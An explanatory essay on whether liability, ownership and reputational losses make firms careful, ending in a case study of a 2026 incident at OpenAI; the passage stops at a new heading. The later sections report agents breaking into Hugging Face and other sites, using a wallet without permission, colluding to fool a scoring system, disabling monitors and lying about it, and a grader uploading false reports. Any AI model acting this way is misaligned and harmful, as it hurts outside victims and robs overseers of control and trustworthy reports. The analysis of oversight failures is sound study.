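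Their method begins with an expert estimate of how likely an accident is and how many people it would kill. It then converts the expected deaths into money, using the values that governments place on preventing a death, and adds the result to the cost of the grant. Suppose two projects each cost $1 million, but one also carries an expected $3 million of harm to outsiders. A funder would normally treat them as equally expensive. Under the proposal, the dangerous one would cost $4 million, and the funder would choose it only if its science was worth the extra $3 million. Nobody would have to quantify the benefits of research, which Gryphon had not managed to do.

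Farquhar and colleagues did not set a price, but they pointed to Gryphon's work as proof that experts can estimate the risk. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports Gryphon's estimates of a 0.002 to 0.1 per cent yearly chance that an accident in American research of this kind would cause a pandemic, and of 4 million to 80 million deaths from a laboratory outbreak of natural flu strains. Multiplying the two low figures gives 80 expected deaths a year, and the two high ones give 80,000. At an illustrative $10 million per life, the whole field would owe between $800 million and $800 billion a year.

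A price that could be wrong by a factor of a thousand is not much of a guide. Farquhar and colleagues reply that funders already make a judgment about the risk, and that people can at least argue about an explicit number. This is a fair reply, because leaving the risk out of the budget prices it at zero, which is certainly too low.

They offer two ways to collect the money. The first is to make laboratories liable for any accident, even without negligence, and require them to buy insurance, so that insurers would set the price. Such a rule would have mattered at Pirbright, where prosecutors could not seek damages because they could not show that a particular party had been negligent. Taxpayers, farmers and shoppers bore the cost instead. The second is to have a public body assess the risk and charge for it in advance. That would also cover harm that is hard to trace, such as a terrorist's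 use of published results, but politicians and researchers might press the assessors for the answer they want.

The proposal has attracted several other objections, many of which its authors raised themselves:

- No insurer could pay for a pandemic that killed hundreds of millions of people. They would cap the liability, which leaves the worst harm unpriced.
- Research would become more expensive. They would raise science budgets to compensate, so that risky projects became dearer only in comparison with safe ones.
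- Dangerous work might move to countries that did not charge for it. Leading journals could demand proof of insurance before publishing.
- Research also benefits people who do not pay for it, so it may seem unfair to charge only for the harm. Global Priorities Project's *Requiring liability insurance for dual-use research with potentially catastrophic consequences*, an early version of the idea, answers that these benefits are the reason research receives public money in the first place.

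The effect on reporting is harder to deal with. A laboratory will report fewer accidents if its premium rises after each report. Farquhar and colleagues suggest forbidding such increases, or ignoring recent accidents when setting a central charge. But then a careless laboratory might pay no more than a careful one. They also suggest that the public body could save paperwork by setting one charge for a whole category of research, which creates the same problem. That charge would influence which experiments get funded, but a laboratory that had paid it would gain nothing by replacing a filter or mending a drain.

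Insurance prices would reward care without punishing honesty only if they depended on precautions that an insurer or inspector can check, such as equipment and training. Farquhar and colleagues expect insurers to offer discounts for these. But inspectors do not always act on what they find. Official advisers visited Bedson's laboratory twice and both times recommended that its smallpox work continue, although its facilities fell far short of the legal requirements.

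## Do companies take more care when their owners pay or their customers are the victims?

The du Ponts could lose relatives, their house and their business in one explosion, so nobody can tell which of these fears made them careful. Financial exposure is easier to study on its own. A law or court ruling sometimes changes what some owners stand to lose without affecting others, so economists can compare how the two groups behave. The best comparisons concern bankers, polluters and oil producers. None involves AI, but they are better evidence than any anecdote of how financial exposure affects care.

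### When the law lets owners lose less

Under the old common law, a woman's money became her husband's when they married, so his creditors could take it. During the nineteenth century, American states passed laws that let wives keep their property. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) uses these laws to study bankers in New England between 1867 and 1880. If his bank failed, a manager who had married before his state passed its law could lose his wife's money as well as his own, while one who married afterwards could lose only his own. If husband and wife each had $20,000 (an invented figure), the law halved the amount the couple could lose.

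Banks whose managers had married after a law was passed borrowed more heavily, were slower to admit losses, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the Long Depression of 1873 to 1878, so both their owners and their customers suffered.

The main doubt is whether the two groups of managers were alike in other ways. Men who married after a law were probably younger than those who married before it, and younger bankers may take more risks anyway. But Koudijs and colleagues found the largest effects among the bankers whose liability fell most, which age alone would not explain. Those bankers were presumably men with rich wives, and they may have differed from their colleagues in ways unrelated to the law.

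Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, studied a similar change for companies that own other companies. A 1980 American law, usually called Superfund, makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, even long after the sites close. A clean-up costs $43 million on average, which can bankrupt the *subsidiary*, the smaller company that ran the site for its parent. Courts disagreed about when the parent had to pay instead. In regions with about half of the plants in the study, courts made parents pay if they controlled their subsidiaries or, in some places, if they merely had the power to control them. Elsewhere, a parent paid only if it had abused the subsidiary's separate legal status, for example to commit fraud.

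In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected the broader rules. After that, a parent company that had not abused the corporate form was liable only if it had run the polluting site itself. The ruling reduced parents' exposure to liability in one half of the sample and changed little in the other.

Over the next five years, plants in the affected regions increased their toxic releases into the ground by 5 to 9 per cent compared with the rest. Akey and Appel allowed for differences between parent companies and between chemicals, so a few dirty firms or industries alone do not explain the result. The plants did not produce more or employ more people, but they cut back on pollution-reducing changes to equipment and production processes by 15 to 17 per cent. Their use of simpler measures, such as better record-keeping, did not change.

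The extra pollution came mainly from subsidiaries in weak financial health. Shavell's theory of judgment-proof companies predicts this, because a parent's liability matters only when the subsidiary cannot pay. Investors seem to have understood what the case was worth, as shares in the parents with the most to gain rose by about 1 per cent around the time of the court hearing.

The ruling removed only part of the owners' liability, which may be partly why the increase was only 5 to 9 per cent. Subsidiaries still had to pay for clean-ups out of their own assets, and another law regulated waste at working sites. The study measures the effect of a modest cut in liability and cannot show what would happen if owners had none.

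One obvious weakness is that the plants reported their own emissions. They had little reason to lie, since the authorities could punish a false report but not a high one, and an official audit found that most industries' figures were within 3 per cent of its surveyors' estimates. A more serious problem is that plants in the affected regions had done more to reduce pollution before 1998 than the other plants had. That could be because their parent companies were more exposed, but it could also mean that they had more pollution to cut. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) may also have become less willing to pursue nearly bankrupt subsidiaries after the ruling, in which case the plants were responding to weaker enforcement as well as to the ruling.

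Toxic waste in the ground mostly threatens neighbours, who are third parties. They had no other way to influence the company, so reducing its liability left them less protected.

Liability does not always deter a company that knows about it. Akey and Appel cite a 2017 paper by Roy Shapira and Luigi Zingales on pollution by DuPont, the chemical company that grew out of the family's powder mills. Shapira and Zingales argue that DuPont understood the legal risk and polluted anyway, because the chance of having to pay was low enough to make pollution the profitable choice. If a company expects to pay for only one harm in ten, it expects to bear about 10 per cent of the cost of the harm it causes, even where the law makes it liable for all of it.

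### When the law makes owners able to pay

Texas, by contrast, passed a law in June 2001 that required every oil and gas producer to have a *bond*, a guarantee that money would be available for environmental damage even if the producer went bankrupt. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), insurers based the price on a producer's ability to pay and its safety record. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the law to test whether producers had been taking risks they could not afford.

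Many producers could have afforded very little, since a fifth of those in the state earned less than about $27,000 a year from oil and gas. The rule took effect for each producer when its annual licence came up for renewal between March 2002 and February 2003. Boomhower estimated what share of producers left the industry in that year and in the year before.

| Producers by size | Left in the year before the rule | Left in the year the rule took effect |
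|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% |

The largest producers, which could already pay for their accidents, were hardly affected. Many smaller producers left the market, and those that remained produced about 5 per cent less.

The environmental effects were much larger than in the Bestfoods study. Before the rule, producers that went out of business often left wells unsealed. These *orphan wells* can leak into groundwater, and their number per lease fell by 65 per cent after the rule. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 23 per cent, and the improvement came from small producers. Blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes uncontrolled from a well, fell by 69 per cent.

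The figure for blowouts is the least certain. Boomhower could not match blowouts to individual producers, so the figure covers the whole state and may reflect something else that changed in Texas at the same time. The other rules Texas introduced in 2001 and 2002 were mostly procedural and are unlikely to explain the fall. When he used neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison, the estimated fall shrank to 51 per cent, with a margin of error from about 5 to 97 per cent.

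It is also unclear how much more careful individual producers became, because some of the improvement came from small producers with the worst records leaving the industry. Larger and cleaner companies then took over most of their production. Taleb and Sandis described the same kind of filter, but Texas could remove bad operators without waiting for each one to have an accident. Neighbours benefit from cleaner water whether producers became more careful or the worst ones left. But a rule that works mainly by driving out companies that can't pay would do less in an industry where even the largest companies can't pay for the worst accidents.

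Owners can also escape their exposure by selling. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that American oil and gas producers often sell low-earning wells, which tend to go to companies with lower revenues. After a sale, wells produce about as much as similar wells, but their owners are less likely to seal them. Sealing a well typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*, a digest from America's National Bureau of Economic Research. A profitable company that sells an old well to a company close to bankruptcy may therefore be passing the duty to clean it up to a buyer that will never do so.

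The Texas rule has not permanently solved the problem. By March 2026 the state had approved public money to seal 3,632 orphan wells, a record, according to IEEFA, a research institute that studies energy finance. The cost of sealing one had risen from $23,807 in 2016 to $55,629. A bond just large enough to seal a well in 2016 would cover less than half the cost ten years later, so a guarantee that does not grow with the potential damage gradually stops being much of an incentive.

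### Bank chiefs who lost fortunes

Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2011), in *Bank CEO incentives and the credit crisis*, examined 95 American banks and found that those whose chief executives owned the largest stakes did not come through the financial crisis of 2008 better than the others, with some evidence that they did worse. This counts against the idea that owning a large part of a company makes its managers careful.

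These executives had a great deal to lose. At the end of 2006, the typical chief executive held shares and options in their own bank worth $35.6 million, and the typical holding was worth more than eight years' pay. James Cayne of Bear Stearns had over $1 billion at stake and Richard Fuld of Lehman Brothers over $900 million. Bear Stearns had to sell itself to a rival in 2008, and Lehman went bankrupt.

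Fahlenbrach and Stulz measured exposure by how many dollars a chief executive would gain or lose if the bank's share price moved by 1 per cent. If one chief executive had almost five times as much at stake as another, his bank's shares returned on average 9.6 percentage points less between July 2007 and December 2008. The percentage of the bank that a chief executive owned was not significantly related to returns. The findings were similar when the researchers left out investment banks, so Cayne and Fuld cannot account for them.

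The comparison is weaker than the ones from New England and Texas because no outside event decided which executives had large holdings. An executive's holding may have become large because his bank had grown quickly through risky lending, in which case the risk-taking led to the large holding rather than resulting from it. Fahlenbrach and Stulz adjusted for each bank's size and its share performance in 2006, but a boom that began earlier could still distort the result. Share returns are also an imperfect measure of care, since a careful bank can be unlucky.

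Their own explanation is that the executives did not see the crisis coming. The executives did not sell their shares before or during the crisis, as they would have if they had expected a crash, and they lost enormous sums. Like a boiler maker that is sure its boilers never explode, they saw no reason to guard against failure.

### Why shares are different from liability

Another reason large shareholdings may fail to make managers careful is that shares gain value when a gamble succeeds and can lose no more than their whole value when it fails. Personal liability adds to a manager's losses from failure without adding to the gains from success.

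Suppose an AI developer is worth $1 billion. Releasing a new model early has a 90 per cent chance of adding $200 million to the company's value and a 10 per cent chance of causing $10 billion of harm, which would bankrupt it. This is a bad gamble for society, because the expected harm is $1 billion and the expected gain is only $180 million. The table shows the average value of early release to the chief executive.

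| What the chief executive could lose | Average gain or loss from early release |
|---|---|
| A 10% shareholding | Gain of $8 million |
| A 20% shareholding | Gain of $16 million |
| A 10% shareholding and $100 million of personal savings | Loss of $2 million |
| A 20% shareholding and $100 million of personal savings | Gain of $6 million |

A chief executive who owns 20 per cent of the company has more to lose than one who owns 10 per cent, and so more "skin in the game", but also has twice as much reason to take the gamble. Putting the chief executive's savings at risk can prevent the gamble, but a larger shareholding would tempt the same person to take it after all.

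This problem is worse at banks because they borrow most of what they invest. Their owners keep the profits when a risk succeeds, but depositors, other lenders or a government may absorb much of a large loss. A chief executive whose interests match the shareholders' may therefore have less reason to protect everyone else. Fahlenbrach and Stulz tested whether shareholders did better when the chief executive's interests matched theirs, not whether the public was safer.

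The New England bankers' liability was closer to the case in the third row of the table. The marriage laws protected part of a banker's household wealth if his bank failed, without changing what he could earn if it succeeded. That may be why the two studies of bankers found different results, although they also covered different periods and used different methods.

Options, which let a manager buy shares later at a price fixed today, are even more lopsided. The manager profits if the share price rises and can choose not to buy if it falls. The evidence on options is mixed. Akey and Appel found that the extra pollution after Bestfoods came from companies whose managers stood to gain the most from large swings in the share price. In the banks, however, Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no sign that managers with this kind of pay had worse results.

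### How to calculate damage to a reputation

A company can also suffer because customers, investors or suppliers no longer trust it. Economists call the resulting loss a *reputational penalty*, and they estimate it from the share price. First, they work out how the shares would probably have moved without the bad news, usually from the movement of the whole market. The difference between that and the actual movement is the *abnormal return*. Multiplying it by the company's value gives the loss in dollars. They then subtract what the company has to pay anyway:

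reputational penalty = abnormal fall in value − fines, damages and repair costs

Imagine a company worth $10 billion whose shares normally move with the market. Newspapers report that it has sold a dangerous product. Over two days the market rises by 1 per cent while the company's shares fall by 3 per cent. The abnormal return is minus 4 per cent, a loss of $400 million. If the company will have to pay $150 million in fines, damages and repairs, the remaining $250 million is the reputational penalty. Investors expect the company to lose that much in future profit because, for example, customers will buy elsewhere.

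A single case proves little. If the shares often rise or fall by 2 per cent for no clear reason, chance alone could account for $200 million of the loss. Researchers average over many cases so that these ordinary movements cancel out. Two other problems are harder to remove. Investors may have guessed the news beforehand, in which case the measured fall is too small. The company may also have been saving money by misbehaving, and having to stop will lower its future profits even if it keeps every customer.

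### Customers can leave, but strangers cannot

Karpoff and two co-authors used this method on companies that broke environmental laws. Their sample was 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, according to *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, a summary of their work by the asset manager Mirova. They measured share returns over two days around the first press report and compared them with the fines, which they could document in 148 cases.

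The companies lost value when the news came out. But *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that the losses were about as large as the legal penalties, and that companies with larger penalties lost more. So investors marked the shares down by roughly what the law would cost the company, with little added for reputation. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the analysis and confirmed it. In more recent data, share prices fell by less, and the average reputational penalty was again indistinguishable from zero.

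By contrast, Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, found large reputational losses among British financial firms. They studied how firms' share prices moved when regulators announced penalties, and found that the reputational loss was nearly nine times the fine. On those figures, a firm fined £10 million would lose almost £90 million more because people trusted it less. Firms suffered such losses only when they had wronged their customers or investors, not when they had harmed third parties.

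The calculation was unusually straightforward in Britain because regulators there did not announce a case until they imposed the penalty, so investors learned of the misconduct and the fine together. In many countries the news comes out in pieces over several years, and each piece moves the share price a little.

Comparing British banks with American polluters could mislead, because a bank depends on trust more than a steelworks does. The British study's own comparison of firms that harmed different kinds of victims is more convincing, because all of them are financial firms. The factor of nine needs more caution because it is a ratio of reputational losses to fines. It can be high because the losses are large or because the fines are small, and it would shrink if regulators raised their fines.

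The pattern fits Trout's argument that companies lose more business for hurting customers than for hurting outsiders. A cheated bank customer can close the account or demand better terms. A polluting factory's customers get the same product at the same price, so the company loses no sales unless they care enough about its neighbours to change supplier. The neighbours need a court or a regulator to make the company pay for the harm.

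Suppose a company has ten million customers who each bring in $20 of profit a year. A failure that harms customers drives away 5 per cent of them, which costs the company $10 million a year. A failure that does the same harm to strangers drives away 0.1 per cent of customers, which costs it $200,000 a year. With no legal penalty, the company would lose 50 times as much from the first failure as from the second.

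Even customers can punish a company only for harm they notice. A saver can see that a bank has taken a fee, but a user may never find out that a chatbot's confident medical answer was wrong. Switching developers can also be expensive for a business that has built its software around one developer's model. Both problems would weaken the reputational penalty for harming customers without increasing the penalty for harming strangers.

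### Share prices and sales after AI failures

How markets respond to harm from AI is much less certain. The studies of banks and polluters make it plausible that a developer will lose business after it hurts its customers and very little after it hurts anyone else, but they do not test that prediction.

The failures of 2025 and 2026 provide only anecdotes. Lemkin refused to trust Replit with another project, and Crane's complaint about PocketOS's deleted data reached a wide audience. Both cases fit the prediction, since both men were customers. But nobody can tell from these cases how many sales a developer lost, let alone whether it became more careful as a result.

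The best-known fall in a share price after a chatbot's mistake involved no victim. In February 2023 Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion of its market value in a day after an advertisement showed its new chatbot, Bard, getting a fact about a space telescope wrong. Investors were probably afraid that Google was falling behind Microsoft, and had little reason to think that Bard had hurt anyone. A fall like that gives a company a reason to check its facts before the next launch, but it may also push the company to catch up quickly, which could mean less testing. A large market reaction to an AI failure therefore doesn't necessarily encourage safety.

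Reputational penalties would be hard to measure for many AI incidents. A company worth $3 trillion can gain or lose $30 billion on an ordinary day, which would hide a reputational loss of $1 billion. The calculation also needs a date on which investors learned of the failure, but many AI harms build up over months before anyone reports them. Finally, the fall in value reflects the failure's effect on the whole company, so losing some AI customers may have little effect on the value of a developer that earns most of its money from advertising or office software.

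AI developers may also share a reputation. Trout compares a possible AI disaster to the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear power station. Such an event could damage public trust in every AI company, including the careful ones. If a disaster cost five developers $2 billion each, the one that caused it would bear only a fifth of the industry's $10 billion loss. The other four would have good reason to press that developer to be careful, but if it refused, they could not separate their reputations from its own.

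### Hanson's case for relying on competition and liability

The economist Robin Hanson expects competition and liability to restrain the makers of AI as they restrain other companies. A developer whose systems hurt people would lose customers to safer rivals and have to compensate its victims. If he is right, AI may need little special treatment.

In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview by AI Impacts, Hanson also argued against putting much effort into the dangers of advanced AI so early. He said people usually do better to wait until a problem appears in a substantial form, because by then they know more about it and have more resources to deal with it. He asked his interviewers to imagine people in the year 1000 trying to prepare for nuclear war or social media addiction. He expected clear signs of trouble before it was too late, since innovation comes mostly in small steps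 and only occasionally in a large one.

The evidence on liability supports Hanson. Owners in three very different industries took more risks when they had less to lose, or fewer when they had more to lose. The evidence on polluters supports him especially well because it shows that liability can protect strangers as well as customers. An AI developer that has to pay for the harm it does to outsiders would probably take fewer risks too.

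But the comparison with other companies is less reassuring than it first appears. The small Texas producers already faced liability and competition, yet many still left their wells for the public to seal. Competition may even have helped the careless ones, because producers that did not expect to pay for cleanup could operate more cheaply than those that did. Ordinary liability began to restrain the small producers only after the state made sure they could pay.

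Competition looks weaker still as a protection for third parties. Over several decades, polluters suffered no clear reputational penalty beyond what the law made them pay. If AI developers are like polluters, competition will do a good deal to protect customers, such as a business whose database an agent might delete, but very little to protect a government agency whose website an agent might break into. Hanson's argument would then depend almost entirely on liability when the victims are third parties.

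Superfund is a useful test of his advice to wait. Congress passed it in 1980, two years after President Carter ordered the evacuation of 900 people living near Love Canal, an old industrial dump in Niagara Falls that was leaking chemicals. Congress did act once the problem was visible, but the response was late and expensive. Cleaning up Love Canal took 21 years and cost $400 million. When the EPA later claimed $4.8 billion from the chemical company Lyondell and $3.6 billion from the mining company Asarco, both went bankrupt, and the agency recovered only a fraction of the money. Waiting was tolerable at Love Canal because the damage stayed in one neighbourhood while people learned how to deal with it.

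Whether there will be as much time with AI depends on how quickly it improves. In 2019 Hanson thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away. Progress since then has been far faster than that estimate implied, which leaves courts, insurers and customers fewer years to learn from small failures. Steady progress would still give some warning, but a rapid series of small advances can make AI much more capable before a lawsuit over the first one reaches a verdict.

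Someone who shares Hanson's outlook could reply that liability should be repaired where it fails. Texas offers some support for this. It improved its producers' record without telling them how to drill, by requiring proof that they could pay for damage and letting private insurers set the price. Those insurers could judge the risk from decades of oil wells, and sealing a typical well cost tens of thousands of dollars.

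## Did OpenAI become more careful after its own systems were hit in 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing knocked out one of the company's internal services. A week later, agents in the same series of tests broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Because the agents harmed OpenAI first, the case is a useful test of whether being harmed makes a developer more careful. After the outage, OpenAI repaired the service and restarted the tests within three days. It made much larger and more expensive changes after the break-in, but by then it also had other reasons to make them.

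### A repair, a restart and a break-in

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and use weaknesses in software. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to sell did most of the damage. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published that August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent getting online without permission | The significance did not reach the leaders who later handled the outage |
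| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network | Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test and advised that the test need not stop |
| 4 July | Agents overloaded an internal service that supplies software to other agents, and it stopped working | Staff repaired it on 5 and 6 July and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing, because OpenAI did not know |
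| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion | The next day, OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged agents' activity in OpenAI's own systems | Staff began stopping the tests and linked them to Hugging Face on 20 July |

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face's own security team caught and stopped the intrusion. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer that thought it might be one of the victims.

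OpenAI discovered its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack because the agents had attacked OpenAI again. By 19 July they had full control of one of its research clusters, which set off the alert. Staff saw no connection with Hugging Face until the next day, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that an attacker had taken those credentials, and said it had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation.

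So being close to the failure helped OpenAI notice it, much as infections among its own staff alerted the vaccine company in Chongqing. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone after 13 July, OpenAI might have learned of the break-in only when Hugging Face traced the server name.

### What the first harm changed

Agents had controlled the internal service since 26 June. OpenAI did not stop the test after an alert on 27 June, but it responded quickly to the outage on 4 July. Staff took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, closed the weaknesses they had found and warned the software's maker. By then they also had better evidence, because the repair work had uncovered signs of a serious compromise, but they looked for those signs only after the service had stopped working.

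OpenAI addressed little beyond what had harmed its own systems. Staff rebuilt the service and restarted the tests, and by 8 July agents had reached the internet again. OpenAI accepts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

The economic model of care offers two possible reasons for carrying on with the test, the first being that OpenAI would bear little of the harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that stopping in June would have cost OpenAI $500,000 in delays, while carrying on created a 1 per cent chance of a break-in that would cost OpenAI $10 million and other people $90 million. The expected loss from carrying on would be $1 million in total but only $100,000 for OpenAI. A company that counted only its own losses would therefore carry on, because stopping would cost it $500,000.

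The other possible reason is that nobody with the power to stop the tests saw how dangerous they were. OpenAI's account supports this, since the people who had seen agents getting online in May were not the people who handled the outage in July. But OpenAI is the only source for this explanation, and ignorance is less embarrassing than indifference. If the explanation is right, the threat of larger damages would probably not have changed what the staff on call decided on 27 June, though it might have mattered earlier by giving the company a stronger reason to get warnings to the right people.

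### Better protection for customers than for strangers

OpenAI reports that the incident did not affect its customers' data or how its products worked. The agents were running without the safeguards that OpenAI builds into those products. OpenAI had a good reason to leave out some of these safeguards, because it wanted to measure the most its models could do and could not measure how well a model attacks software if the model refuses to try.

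That reason does not apply to monitoring, which does not limit what an agent can do. OpenAI already had automated monitors that read the reasoning a model writes as it works. The monitors covered many of its most advanced training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not these tests. OpenAI later worked out that its newer monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

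OpenAI also tested how its models behave on ExploitGym with the instructions and software that surround them in ChatGPT. With these in place, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI ran this experiment itself, after the event, but the result suggests that customers were getting a much safer version of the technology than the one OpenAI tested on its own network.

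British financial firms lost far more value for wronging customers than for harming outsiders, and OpenAI's priorities look consistent with that. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a different reason for them, saying the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, where capable models had access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. On this account, OpenAI simply misjudged how dangerous a closed test could be. Both explanations could be true, since a company is likely to think harder about dangers to its own systems and customers.

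### The changes of July and August

OpenAI took stronger measures once it knew what its agents had done. On 20 July it blocked all runs of ExploitGym and reduced its research systems' internet access. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the new controls would slow its research. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the internal model that had led the attack.

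On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. It also extended monitoring to all training and testing of this kind in which the model used tools and was at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack.

OpenAI's new rules make a pause the default after the most serious alerts. The safety, security and research teams are called in and are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. By contrast, on 27 June the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. OpenAI also promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

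These precautions are expensive. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring needs about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors, or $20 million for every $100 million of computing. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports outside experts' estimate that the computing for OpenAI's investigation alone cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI could have announced something cheaper if it only wanted to look careful.

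It is harder to say how much of this OpenAI did because of the break-in. On 7 August it had concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. Its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, committed it to pausing development of a model that reached that level. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said the slowdown was not about any single incident, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*.

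The finding about Astra cannot explain the controls of late July, because they came before it. Either of the two causes could explain the pause in training and the wider monitoring. OpenAI had also shown some caution before it announced its part in the break-in. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz praised the company for pausing internal use of another model while it built safeguards, and for publishing the details.

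Other decisions are harder to interpret. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that the company moved this work into the teams that build its systems. The move could weaken the assessments by giving them to people with products to finish. It could also bring warnings to people who can act on them, which didn't happen in May. By mid-October, a version of Astra was OpenAI's flagship product. This shows that the company's caution had limits, but the release wasn't necessarily careless.

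### What the independent investigators could check

OpenAI invited two outside organisations to examine what its agents had done: METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack, mainly to learn how to fool the test's scoring system.

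The researchers took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free access to AI models for their analysis. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but the researchers said they had marked every removal that was important to their conclusions. They admitted worrying that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, but they stood by their findings.

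Their investigation provides good evidence about the agents but little about how careful OpenAI was. It concentrated on the week from 7 to 13 July, after the decision to let the test continue, and did not cover OpenAI's plans for preventing another incident. So the public has only OpenAI's word for why staff carried on in June, what they understood when they restarted the tests, and how fully the company has kept its promises since. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has called for outsiders to investigate the causes of such incidents. Such an investigation could cover the company's decisions as well as its agents' behaviour.

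### Failures from before and after the changes

By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents doing things nobody had authorised. Most of them happened before the August changes, so the total doesn't prove that those changes failed. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, dates most of the cases to May or June and the earliest to January. OpenAI found or disclosed most of them months later.

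On 26 June, during a test, a model paid for something with cryptocurrency from a wallet it had no permission to use. OpenAI discovered this in September. Another agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first blocked it. The June breach of the Australian Medicare site also came before the changes. These cases show how little OpenAI had been watching its agents in the spring. If anything, its later discovery of them suggests that it had begun to look for such incidents.

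The October cases are better evidence about the new safeguards. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes two of them. On 3 October, an agent repairing a testing system switched off security alerts after being told not to send messages on the company's chat app. On 6 October, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer that it had not. The same day, a model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to upload false reports of its findings.

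In August OpenAI had said that it would monitor all work in which Astra-class models used tools. The removal of a monitor two months later suggests that this promise was hard to keep. OpenAI also said that agents had launched software with the monitoring turned off in several other cases, and that it had no satisfying explanation for this. However, both monitoring failures happened during internal coding work, and Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not rate them among its most severe.

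OpenAI seems to have become quicker to disclose its failures. It published the two monitoring cases on 20 October, about two weeks after they happened, but took almost four months to disclose the unauthorised payment. However, this comparison is biased in OpenAI's favour, because anyone looking in late October could have seen only the October failures that it had disclosed within a few weeks. If others took as long as the June cases did, they would not appear until early 2027. For the same reason, a small number of published cases from the autumn would not show that the agents were behaving better.

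### The wiki that OpenAI did not mention

From mid-May, OpenAI's agents took over DseWiki, a German-language forum about coding, and made more than 15,000 edits to it. OpenAI did not tell the public. After outside researchers published the evidence in September, the company said this was because the episode was "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Reuters reported that OpenAI had known for weeks and said nothing while it was under pressure over Hugging Face.

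The agents misbehaved before OpenAI made its changes, but OpenAI stayed silent about it well into the period when it was promising to do better. It had handled the Hugging Face breach very differently. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI explained that the earlier breach had damaged the security of both companies, so it went through the normal process for security incidents and became public the next day. OpenAI saw the wiki incident as another example of agents misbehaving, which it had already written about in its research.

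OpenAI had a procedure ready when the agents damaged its own systems as well as someone else's, but that procedure did not cover the case where they damaged only an outsider's website. This difference is some of the clearest evidence in the episode that closeness matters. However, the two cases also differed greatly in severity, which alone might explain the different treatment.

OpenAI's quick announcement about Hugging Face also does not prove that it was being candid. Hugging Face had already told the public and the police about the attack, and it had the name of an OpenAI server in its records, so OpenAI could hardly have kept its part secret for long. The owners of a small wiki had much less power to make the company explain itself.

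Publicity seems to have changed this. On 9 September, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reported that sites other than the wiki had also been affected. A week later, OpenAI published six more incidents under a new disclosure policy. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that it was also introducing a new process for staff to raise safety problems. OpenAI may have been planning these changes already, but it was only after the researchers' revelations that it admitted it was "past time" to set standards for sharing such incidents.

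### Anthropic, Meta and the missing comparison

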